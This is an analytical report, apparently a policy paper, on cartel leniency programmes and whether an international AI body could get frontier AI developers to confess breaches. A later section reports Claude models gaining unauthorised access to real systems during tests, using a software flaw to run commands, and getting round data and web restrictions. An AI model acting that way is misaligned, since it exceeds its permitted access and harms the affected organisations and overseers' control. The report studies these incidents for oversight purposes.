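Ngobese thought that sharing information would discourage few firms from applying, because most apply in several countries at almost the same time. Ngobese still advised authorities with new programmes to avoid close cooperation until firms had begun to apply. The advice is sensible, because a firm that does not yet trust one authority will be even more reluctant to confess if several others may read its statement.

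### What leniency laws did to profits

Because countries adopted leniency laws at different times, economists can compare firms in countries that had just passed one with firms in countries that had not. *The effects of global leniency programs on margins and mergers* (Dong, Massa and Žaldokas, 2019) makes this comparison for 54,189 firms in 63 countries between 1990 and 2012. After a country passed a leniency law, firms' gross margins, the share of revenue left after paying the direct costs of what they sell, fell by 14.8% relative to their earlier average. A firm that had kept $30 of every $100 in sales would then have kept about $25.60.

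This is a large effect, especially as many of the firms had probably never belonged to a cartel. Governments may have passed leniency laws alongside other reforms that also lowered margins, so Dong and colleagues compared similar firms in countries with similar incomes. They also examined laws passed in the countries that a firm's industry exported to, since a Brazilian exporter's margins, for example, have little influence on when France passes a leniency law. Both tests gave consistent results, and the second is some of the best evidence that one country's leniency law affects firms based in another.

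*Busted! Now What?* (Dong, Massa and Žaldokas, 2014), an earlier version of the study, found that the number of cartels convicted in a country rose by 154% after it adopted a leniency law. Together with the lower margins, this suggests that the laws weakened cartels or prevented some from forming, though more convictions alone do not mean fewer cartels.

Some firms seem to have bought their competitors instead. In the 2019 study, the annual value of a firm's mergers rose from 0.6% to 1.3% of its assets after a leniency law. When suppliers announced these mergers, the share prices of their likely customers fell, which suggests that investors expected those customers to pay more. *The Anticompetitive Effect of Minority Share Acquisitions* (Heim, Hüschelrath and colleagues, 2022), which covers 63 countries, found a similar response. Firms immediately bought more minority stakes in domestic rivals,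 but only where the leniency programme was considered effective.

The size of such effects may depend heavily on American firms. Dasgupta and Žaldokas, using a similar design, found that firms' assets grew about seven percentage points faster after a leniency law, as firms invested to compete. When they excluded American firms, the estimate fell to about two points and was no longer statistically significant. The result still held outside the United States when they looked at laws in export markets, so American firms do not explain all of it.

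Researchers have also judged leniency by how long cartels last. Borrell, García and colleagues (2024), in *Short and Long Run Effects of Leniency Programs on Cartel Stability*, compared the EU with Spain, which began using leniency only in 2008. Their summary for Competition Policy International covers 182 cartel decisions. Cartels already running when leniency arrived had lasted unusually long. Brenner had looked for this sign that weak cartels were collapsing, but had not found it. Cartels that formed after leniency arrived did not last as long as those that had begun and ended before it.

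The same summary gives some support to the objection that leniency mostly exposes weak cartels. Spanish firms in cartels that nobody reported had higher revenues than comparable firms outside cartels, while firms in cartels that a member reported did not. Either members reported the least profitable cartels, or fear of being reported had kept those cartels' prices down.

### The fall in applications and the partial recovery

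Firms began to use leniency programmes less when the programmes were most widespread. Applications fell by 65% across 51 jurisdictions between 2015 and 2021, including the 58% drop that Lapenta reports for OECD countries. They fell by 60% in Europe and by about two-thirds in both Latin America and the Asia-Pacific region.

The OECD's newer figures continue to 2024 but leave out the United States. The table converts the OECD's yearly growth rates into an approximate index, with 2015 as 100.

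| Year | Leniency applications | Cartel raids |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 100 | 100 |
| 2017 | 75 | 111 |
| 2019 | 67 | 117 |
| 2020 | 36 | 42 |
| 2021 | 41 | 89 |
| 2022 | 50 | 83 |
| 2023 | 79 | 72 |
| 2024 | 63 | 71 |

Leniency applications more than doubled between 2020 and 2023, when OECD (2025) counted 383, the most since 2016. They fell by 20% in 2024, to more than a third below their 2015 level. A few busy authorities can greatly affect these totals, since only six OECD countries received more than 100 applications between 2015 and 2021.

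The European Commission has done better than most authorities. In October 2024, a senior official said that leniency applications to the Commission had risen for the fourth year running, according to A&O Shearman's *Global immunity and leniency activity sees little uptick in 2024* (2025). The official gave no total, so it is unclear how much of the earlier fall in applications had been reversed.

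A&O Shearman's *Strengthening Investigative Powers Signifies A Continued Appetite For Enforcement* (2026) counted 26 cases decided in 2025 that involved leniency, up from 21 in 2024. Many of the leniency applications in those cases must have arrived years earlier. No worldwide count of applications seems to be available yet for 2025 or 2026, but Maria Jaspers, the Commission's director for cartels, called the current volume of applications "healthy", and the Canadian and Singaporean authorities reported increases.

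### Why firms stopped confessing

Many lawyers blame damages suits for the fall in leniency applications. A leniency applicant can be the easiest cartel member to sue, because it seldom appeals and the decision against it becomes final first. Lapenta examined nine EU countries and found that applications fell in most of them after they made such suits easier, but in some the fall had started earlier. Applications also fell in the United States, where customers have been able to sue for much longer (Competition Policy International, 2022). Applications to the Commission have recovered even though applicants still face these suits, which is further evidence that the suits are not the whole explanation.

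Confessing to many authorities is also expensive, and it can expose a firm to regulators outside competition law. UBS, the Swiss bank that confessed first in the yen interest rate case, still faced an American prosecution for wire fraud and paid fines to financial regulators in the United States and Britain. But only 17% of practitioners in a 2019–20 survey named administrative burden as the main reason for the decline. The timing also fits this explanation poorly, because 54 of the 63 countries in Dasgupta and Žaldokas's list had adopted leniency by 2012, three years before the recorded fall begins. However, closer cooperation between authorities since then may have increased the burden.

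Leniency applications may fall because the remaining cartels are better at keeping their members loyal. South Africa received about 83 applications between 2007 and 2011 but only about 20 in the next five years. Over the same period, its cartel investigations rose from roughly 41 to 101 a year. Ngobese concluded that cartels had not become rarer and that the surviving ones had stronger ties between members. However, the figure of 41 is Ngobese's estimate, because the authority did not count cartel cases separately at first. The authority's new cartel division may also have found cases that would previously have been missed.

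A more hopeful possibility is that there are fewer cartels to report. The OECD suggests that record fines between 2016 and 2018 may have deterred some firms, and others may have merged with their competitors. This could explain a slow decline but not easily the rebound after 2020, since cartels are unlikely to have become twice as common in three years. The pandemic is a simpler explanation for the sudden drop and part of the rebound. Raids fell by 64% in 2020, so firms had less reason to confess quickly, and some probably waited.

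Authorities may also have relied too heavily on leniency, as Lapenta suggested. Harrington and Chang (2015), in *When Can We Expect a Corporate Leniency Program to Result in Fewer Cartels?*, show that a programme can even increase the number of cartels if it takes staff away from other cases. But raids outside the United States rose by about 17% between 2015 and 2019, while applications fell by a third. Raids are an imperfect measure of enforcement effort, since some will have followed confessions, but the increase makes it hard to attribute the decline in leniency applications before the pandemic to a general retreat from enforcement.

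## What an international AI body would need to make leniency work

Competition authorities have laws, investigators and courts, yet their leniency applications still fell. An international AI body would have to create all three or rely on its members for them. As of December 2026, many governments and developers have promised to report dangerous incidents and allow outside testing, but their joint statements include no penalty that a company could avoid by confessing.

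### What governments and developers have promised

Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), on 21 September. It asks UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene governments when AI reaches certain levels of capability. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), published a day later, put the number of countries at 21. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

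Two leading developers had already supported similar ideas. In June, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown in frontier development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. A week earlier, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had said that slowing AI development worldwide would probably be good if it were possible. The September statement echoed Anthropic's own proposal for a global body, according to *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026). But companies that support a watchdog in general may still resist its fines later.

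Britain, France and Japan did sign a later text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), along with six other countries and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to share timely information about serious incidents, such as a loss of control over an AI system. The governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The declaration sets no penalties and offers no immunity.

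Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and wants it to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

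The plan for the compact includes neither an inspectorate nor penalties.

The United States has a separate accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, reports that each company has also promised to form a safety-monitoring team by that date and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later. These pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

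### What the detailed proposals contain

Researchers have worked out in more detail how an international body could check compliance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty to halt work on AI much more capable than people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examine how states could check that others are keeping such agreements.

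| Proposal | Inspections | Whistleblowers | Penalties | Immunity for a firm that confesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Continuous monitoring of declared sites, and up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country | A ban on retaliation, and asylum | National penalties for firms and researchers; sanctions or force against states | None in the articles on verification and enforcement |
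| Baker and colleagues | A supplement to stronger methods | One of six main methods | Not the subject of the report | Not among the six methods |
| Scher and Thiergart | Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Recommended, along with interviews | Outside the report's scope | Outside the report's scope |

Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training an AI model using more than 10²⁴ calculations. Any set of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility open to inspectors. Once the treaty's executive council had approved an inspection by consensus, a country would have 24 hours to open the suspected site. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so each could apparently block an inspection of its own sites.

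The draft treaty protects employees, contractors and officials who report violations in good faith. It cancels any confidentiality agreement that would silence them and forbids retaliatory criminal charges. These protections might help an engineer who had taken part in a violation, but the article does not say whether prosecuting the engineer for the violation itself would count as retaliation. Scher and colleagues also considered paying whistleblowers, but warned that states might see this as paying citizens to betray their countries.

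The closest thing to leniency in the draft treaty is a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries in banned areas of research. The draft contains no guarantee that a laboratory using the system would escape punishment.

These proposals probably leave out leniency for companies because they deal mainly with governments that cheat. If a developer confesses to work that secretly breaks a treaty with its government's involvement, it exposes that government too, and a foreign body can do little to protect the developer at home. Leniency is better suited to a company that has also deceived its own government.

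### Five powers that make confession worthwhile

The cartel cases suggest that an authority needs five powers before firms have much reason to confess to it. An international AI body would have to get most of these powers from someone else.

| Power | How cartel authorities get it | Who could supply it for AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear offence | Laws against price-fixing | National parliaments |
| A chance of detection without a confession | Raids, subpoenas, complaints and whistleblowers | Member states' investigators, chip makers and cloud companies |
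| Penalties on firms and people | Fines and, in some countries, prison | National courts, or a regulator that member states allow to impose fines |
| Something the firm cannot do without | Customers and assets in the authority's territory | Large markets, or suppliers of chips and cloud computing |
| A promise of immunity that courts respect | Prosecutors and regulators waive penalties they control | Member states acting together, through a treaty and matching national laws |

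#### A clear offence

Leniency needs clear rules, because a company can hardly confess to falling short of an aim such as keeping AI a force for good. The draft treaty's limit on training is clearer, because engineers can count calculations. But the body might have to lower that limit repeatedly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. Baker and colleagues add that a rule may be easy to verify and still miss the danger it was meant to prevent.

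Concealment may be a better offence to start with. Members could require developers to report serious incidents by a deadline and make it illegal to hide them or to falsify test results. These rules would not depend on how much computing a dangerous model needs. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would set a similar deadline, requiring essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

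Whatever the rule, each member would have to put it into national law. The United States did this for the Chemical Weapons Convention with a 1998 act that applied the treaty to American companies. But Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain plans to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. If every member waited this way, no national court could enforce the body's rules.

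#### Detection without a confession

Large data centres are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s, partly from their power use. The supply chain is also narrow. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and ASML in the Netherlands makes all the machines that print their finest features. Sales records could therefore show who has enough chips to train a frontier model, and cloud companies know who rents theirs.

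But even after finding a data centre, investigators would need documents or an insider to learn whether its owner has hidden a bad test result. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models. If each of 287 people knew about a violation and had an independent 0.1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 25%. With 30 people, it would be about 3%. A developer could keep knowledge of a violation within a small group, and as AI takes over more of the research, fewer people may need to know.

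Many of the technical checks are not ready either. Baker and colleagues expect cheaters to be able to get around monitoring devices in or near AI chips until engineers solve several open problems. In its early years, the body would therefore depend heavily on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies.

#### Penalties and the means to collect them

The draft treaty leaves each government to punish its own companies and researchers. A government might punish a developer lightly if it considers the developer important to its economy or army. Members could agree on minimum penalties, or let the body fine companies itself. Prison sentences would still have to come from national courts. Every member would also need to make the offence a crime, or executives could avoid extradition as many cartel managers did.

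A fine also has to be collectable. Let *V* be the future profit that a developer expects from the members' markets, and *A* the assets that it has there. A developer that refuses to pay loses both, so it will pay only if the fine is less than *V* + *A*. Suppose the body fines a developer $10 billion, and the developer has $4 billion of expected profit and $1 billion of assets in member countries. It would lose only $5 billion by leaving, so *F* in the earlier cost calculation would be 5, not 10, and a larger fine would not raise it.

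Cutting off chips would be a stronger threat, because a frontier developer cannot train new models without them. But the countries that control the supply are mostly absent from the September call. Nvidia is American, TSMC is Taiwanese, and the main makers of the memory in AI processors are South Korean and American. The Netherlands did sign, and it could restrict ASML's exports. But that would reduce the supply of new chips for every developer and leave chips already in use unaffected, so it would be a poor way to punish one developer. Cloud companies could suspend a single customer, but the largest are American, and some developers have their own data centres.

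#### A promise that courts respect

The Antitrust Division can promise not to prosecute because it is the prosecutor, and the European Commission can waive a fine because it sets the fine. A letter of immunity from an AI body would bind a French or Canadian prosecutor only if that country's law required it. Members would have to agree by treaty to honour the letter, then pass laws that stopped their authorities from using the confession against the company. They could also copy the EU's system of summary applications, so that one filing would hold a company's place in the queue for leniency in every member country.

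The promise of leniency would need to cover damages too, or at least limit them. In the Paris Declaration, governments recognised the need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm across borders. New liability laws could make developers more careful, but they would also make confession more expensive unless they reduced damages for leniency applicants, as ACPERA does.

Confidentiality is a particular weakness of the draft treaty, which requires its technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives. A developer in either country that confessed to the body would therefore also be confessing to the other country's government. Few companies would accept this, and their own governments might forbid them to confess. A workable leniency offer would need a separate office for confessions, with strict limits on what it could pass to any government.

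### The European Commission and the IAEA as models

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material into weapons, is the usual model for an AI inspectorate. According to Scher and colleagues, it monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities and uses over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. But it negotiates the terms of inspection with each state and relies on other states to respond if a government cheats. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite UN sanctions.

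The IAEA can't fine companies that run reactors, so it has no fine to waive in return for a confession. Its rules also don't protect employees from retaliation by their own governments. Governments have sometimes made deals with states that admitted to weapons programmes, but a company couldn't apply for one.

The European Commission deals with companies directly. It fined Korean and Taiwanese panel makers without asking their governments for permission, and it could spare Samsung because it decided the fines itself. EU members gave it this power by treaty and accept the rulings of a common court. The Commission is therefore the better model for leniency, but it is harder to copy because few governments outside the EU have ever let an international authority fine their companies.

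The Commission's weakness is that it cannot search offices abroad, such as those in California or Taipei. In the LCD case, it relied on documents that companies gave it. An AI body would need both the Commission's power over companies and a right to enter their sites, similar to the IAEA's. For example, a treaty could guarantee inspectors access while a group of members enforced a common set of fines.

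Speed would be another problem. The Commission's air cargo case lasted 20 years. In that time, a dangerous AI model would have become obsolete or already done its damage. The draft treaty gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. Those deadlines suit an emergency, but a company facing a multibillion-dollar fine would expect time to see the evidence and appeal. The body could order a developer to pause within days and decide the fine later.

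### A coalition without the United States or China

At least 24 countries have signed the September call, the Paris Declaration or both. They include Germany, France, Britain, Japan and Canada, which together make up a large market. A coalition like this could pass common rules for any developer that sells AI services to its people, wherever the developer is based, and it would not need the United States or China to sign. European law already applies to foreign cartels in this way.

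A coalition could also grow, just as leniency spread from one country to dozens in about two decades. Each new member would increase *V*, the profit a developer would lose by leaving, and therefore the largest fine the coalition could collect.

*How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, argues that Britain can lead on global safeguards but needs the support of the United States and China. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), Enikos' Greek summary of a Politico report on Britain's "coalition of the willing", describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies as obstacles to agreement. If the United States opposed the coalition, it could threaten tariffs or forbid American developers to hand over evidence.

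The history of European leniency supports the sceptics. Most of the early cases Stephan examined had an American counterpart, so Europe's offer of leniency probably worked partly because firms already feared American prosecutors. A coalition without the United States would lack a comparable threat, and most of the witnesses and documents would be in countries where it could not search.

Market access also gives little control over what a developer does before it sells anything. A company could train a dangerous model, use it only for its own research, and have no customers in member countries. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download may earn little from the coalition's markets and so have little to lose there. Scher and colleagues object more broadly that other developers would carry on despite a partial agreement. They estimate that even if the whole United States paused,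 the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

These objections are strong against a coalition that tries to halt frontier development, but weaker against one that punishes developers for lying about products they sell to its members. The coalition could demand safety records as a condition of sale, pay whistleblowers, and offer immunity to a company that corrected a false report before anyone exposed it. It would still be unlikely to catch a company that stayed silent. If the United States joined later, its investigators could search the developers' offices, and companies would have much more reason to accept the same offer of immunity.

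## Would frontier AI developers confess to it?

No international body can punish frontier AI developers, so no developer has had to choose between confessing to one and keeping quiet. Comparing what a developer would lose by confessing with what it would lose by keeping quiet, as in the cartel cases, still gives a rough idea of what it would do.

### Two developers or one

The cases and probabilities below are hypothetical. Suppose a group of countries makes it illegal to train a model above a shared limit, and offers full immunity to the first developer that confesses. Any other violator pays 10% of a year's revenue, the European Commission's cap on cartel fines. For Anthropic, which nobody has accused of such a breach, the fine would be $6.8 billion, based on the third-quarter revenue of $17 billion ($68 billion annualized) reported in its November 2026 securities filing.

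A training breach has no overcharged customers, so the calculation can leave out damages. *G*, which was the future profit from a cartel in the earlier formula, becomes the value of the lead the developer gains from the breach. Suppose this is $4 billion. A developer that confesses must stop using the model and loses that amount. A developer that stays silent loses the $4 billion and also pays the fine, for a total of $10.8 billion, but only if someone exposes the breach. Confessing therefore costs less on average when the chance of exposure is above 37%.

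Suppose two developers secretly agree to exceed the limit. Each thinks there is a 10% chance that the body will discover the breach unaided, a 15% chance that an employee will report it, and a 30% chance that the other developer will confess. A developer that breaks the limit alone faces only the first two risks.

| Hypothetical case | Chance of exposure | Expected cost of silence | Cost of confessing |
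|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers | 46% | $5.0 billion | $4 billion |
| One developer | 24% | $2.5 billion | $4 billion |
| One developer, with supplier reports and resident auditors | 45% | $4.9 billion | $4 billion |

Each of the two developers would do better to confess, but the lone developer would do better to stay silent. Confessing also forces the partner to stop, so the developer that confesses doesn't fall behind it. The lone developer's lead is probably worth more than $4 billion, because no competitor shares it.

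In the last row, a cloud company that must report large training runs has a 10% chance of exposing the breach, and auditors working inside the developer have a 20% chance. Together they almost make up for the missing partner. The calculation treats these chances as independent, which overstates the chance of exposure, because one well-hidden set of records could keep both the auditors and the employees from finding the breach.

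An authority also gets less in return for forgiving a lone developer. Cartel authorities forgive one firm so that they can convict the others, but a lone developer has no accomplices to convict. It might even break the limit on purpose, learn what it can from the training run, and confess when auditors are close to catching it. Even if it deleted the model, its researchers would remember what worked. The body could halve the fine for lone violators instead of waiving it. Confessing would then cost $7.4 billion, which would be cheaper than silence only if the chance of exposure were above 69%. None of the three developers in the table would confess on those terms.

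### A fine against the value of a lead

A lead worth $4 billion is a modest assumption. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026. A fine of $6.8 billion is about 0.4% of that.

| Value of the lead | Share of $1.75 trillion | Confession is cheaper when the chance of exposure is above |
|---|---|---|
| $1.75 billion | 0.1% | 20% |
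| $4 billion | 0.2% | 37% |
| $17.5 billion | 1% | 72% |
| $87.5 billion | 5% | 93% |

If the breach added just 1% to the company's value, the developer would confess only when it was fairly sure that someone would expose the breach. The fine would have to be about $41 billion, or 60% of a year's revenue, for the developer to confess once the chance of exposure reached 30%.

Nobody knows what a lead is worth. In May 2026 a fundraising round valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to Arab News' *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* (2026). Its value therefore rose by about $785 billion in six months, more than 100 times the fine. Much of that rise must have had other causes, such as growing sales and the money raised in the share offering, but it suggests that a fine of this size might matter little to shareholders.

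Anthropic has also argued that its position matters for safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a critic's complaints about the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place" and its deals for $500 billion in computing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company can raise industry standards far more effectively from the frontier. He may be right, but executives who believe this could, unlike managers who fixed vitamin prices, persuade themselves that confessing to a breach and losing the lead would make the world less safe.

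Anthropic (2026) proposed in a June policy framework that penalties for failing to test models or report incidents should increase with a developer's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations. But revenue is a poor measure of how much a developer gains by violating the rules, because investors value a fast-growing company mostly for what they expect it to earn later.

Losing access to chips or customers would work better, because a developer would lose more when its lead is worth more. Suppose a suspension costs a developer twice what it gained from the breach. If caught, it loses the gain and twice as much again, so it loses less by confessing whenever the chance of exposure is above one in three. That threshold is the same whether the lead is worth $4 billion or $400 billion. A six-month ban on all sales would cost Anthropic $34 billion in revenue at its third-quarter rate, five times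 the fine. Halting its training for that long could also end its lead, if Scher and colleagues are right that the nearest Chinese company would catch up with a paused United States in only about six months.

The threat of suspension has to be credible, though, and governments and businesses that depend on a developer's models might refuse to switch them off. Anthropic's framework suggests a narrower remedy, which is to ban the developer from deploying further models until it corrects the violation. Existing customers could then keep using the models they have.

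Personal liability would matter most when a company stands to gain more than any fine that could be collected from it. The framework would require each developer to name the officer mainly accountable for its safety rules and to certify every year that it follows them, with civil penalties for material misrepresentation. If knowingly certifying falsely could also lead to prison, that officer would have a strong reason to press for a confession, as long as the company's immunity covered its staff.

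### Obstacles that price-fixers did not face

A developer's own government may want the breach to continue. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the White House's terms for companies in the voluntary American accord as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves. Those terms are far from an order to break a treaty, but a government that sees its developers' lead as a national asset could protect a developer that stays silent and punish one that confesses abroad.

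Leniency offers little to a developer whose government ordered the breach, so other countries would have to rely on inspections and intelligence instead. Leniency is better suited to a developer that has also deceived its own government, provided that the developer's country has joined the agreement and its prosecutors will honour the immunity.

Secrecy laws could stop a developer from confessing even if it wanted to. A company that trains models for an army or an intelligence agency may commit a crime by describing the work to foreign inspectors. One solution is a national office with security-cleared staff, which would hear the confession and tell the international body only that a breach had occurred and ended. Other countries would have to trust that office, and they are unlikely to if they distrust its government.

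A more ordinary problem is that confessing could expose trade secrets. Evidence of a cartel is mostly old prices and meeting minutes, which its members already know, but evidence of a training breach could include the methods that made the model better, which every competitor would like to have. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, ran into this problem when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers.

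In the same assessment, METR saw the evidence, published its main conclusions freely, and said which important evidence it could not discuss. An international body could get round the problem in a similar way, by inspecting records on the developer's premises and publishing only its findings. Outsiders would have to take more on trust than they do in a cartel case, where the European Commission publishes long decisions full of quoted emails.

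A late confession may also come too late to be useful, because a developer can't recall a model that thieves have copied or that it has released for anyone to download, whereas cartel members can repay customers years afterwards. The body could reserve full immunity for developers that confess within a short deadline. Anthropic's framework would allow 15 days for reporting critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model. But a developer that missed a strict deadline would have less reason to confess at all. A smaller reduction in penalties for late confessions would keep some incentive, and even a late warning could help others prepare.

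Finally, an agreement between developers to limit training may be illegal. Under the Sherman Act, courts normally condemn agreements between competitors to restrict output without considering the reasons for them. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause could fall under this rule. The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that the agreement existed. A developer that confessed to breaking a private pause agreement would be providing evidence of that agreement and could face treble damages as a result.

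The legal risk depends on the design. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, compares four versions of a pause that other researchers had proposed:

| Type of pause | Antitrust risk in the United States |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract to pause if a model fails safety tests | Considerable |
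| Each developer signs separately with a shared auditor, which tells the others to pause when one model fails | Uncertain, but easier to defend |
| The law requires a pause | None for complying with the law |

The best reply is therefore to put the limit into law, as an international body would need its members to do anyway. It is less clear how American courts would treat American developers that jointly followed a foreign limit their own country had not adopted. Congress could also protect private agreements. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests amending a law that gives joint research milder antitrust treatment but excludes agreements to restrict output. Developers could also ask the Justice Department for its view of a specific plan before they carry it out.

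### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic's reports about its own models are some of the best available evidence of how a developer handles bad news. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had given them a real connection.

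Anthropic found those three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models had done, but it missed a fourth. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that staff came across the overlooked transcripts in August, while collecting material to share with METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. An outside request had led Anthropic to the fourth incident, much as raids on one cartel led suppliers to look for others.

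On 9 October Anthropic disclosed milder behaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes Claude using a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and getting round restrictions on data and web access. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but did not name the organisations publicly, partly at their request. It judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

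METR's reviews were more critical of how the company assesses itself. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. The report had also counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion, based on other evidence. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

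The August report shows how a company can be accurate and still leave out something important. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. A developer close to a legal limit would have the same temptation to describe itself as safely below it.

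Outside access has improved. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal report to work from when they reviewed another part of the August report in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but made no redactions. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic began that month to give six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, and that it has no veto over the risk analysis they publish. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. The last objection matters most for leniency, because auditors raise the chance of exposure only if a developer with something to hide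 cannot end their access.

### Why disclosing an incident is easier than confessing

Anthropic decided when to disclose these incidents, how to describe them and what to leave out. It kept its models and paid no fine. The disclosures carried some legal risk, since unauthorised access to a computer can be a crime, but the company could truthfully say the incidents were unintended. A developer that confessed to secretly exceeding a training limit would admit that its managers had chosen to break the law. It would have to give investigators whatever they asked for, name the people responsible, and surrender the model.

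Disclosure can also benefit a company. Experts interviewed for PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought that both developers were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. The disclosures may still be sincere, but they are weak evidence of what a company would do when honesty would harm it. Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the hacking incidents were best understood as the result of a faulty set-up, not of misaligned goals. The company later backed away from that letter.

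Still, a firm has to discover its own breach before it can confess, and Anthropic has shown that a developer can search its records at very large scale. Google, Meta and OpenAI have also accepted some outside scrutiny by joining Anthropic in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside their companies, published as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

### Would employees report a breach?

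If a developer breaks the rules alone, its own staff are the people most likely to expose it. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020, chosen at random from public lists of well-known cases. At least 90% were insiders, mostly mid-level employees or executives. At least 87% seemed to have acted partly for moral reasons, while the prospect of money played a part in 27% of cases. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation.

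These results are encouraging in one respect, because people spoke up even though few could expect a reward and many had reason to fear for their careers. But moral motives help only if employees think the breach is wrong. Staff who believe the world is safer if their company leads AI development may see a secret training run as regrettable but necessary.

Rewards could persuade some of those who hesitate. American financial regulators pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their tips. On a $6.8 billion fine, that would be between $680 million and about $2 billion. Beri and Baker suggest paying a higher percentage for AI, unless the penalties are large enough to make that unnecessary, because whistleblowers may give up lucrative careers in a small, close-knit industry. They cite a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Meta had offered some of his staff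 signing bonuses of $100 million. Even the $680 million reward would be several times that.

The study can't be used to estimate how likely an employee is to report a breach, because it includes only people who did so successfully. The 15% in the hypothetical cases is therefore a guess. The 30 cases in the sample are also famous, and may differ from the many in which the whistleblower stayed anonymous. Where the wrongdoing was ongoing and its end date is known, it typically lasted about three years, and a frontier model would be long out of date by then.

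Half of the whistleblowers first raised the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported it to someone outside. A developer that received such a complaint would have a short time to confess before the employee went to the authorities. It could also use that time to silence the employee, so the body would need to protect people from the moment they complained internally.
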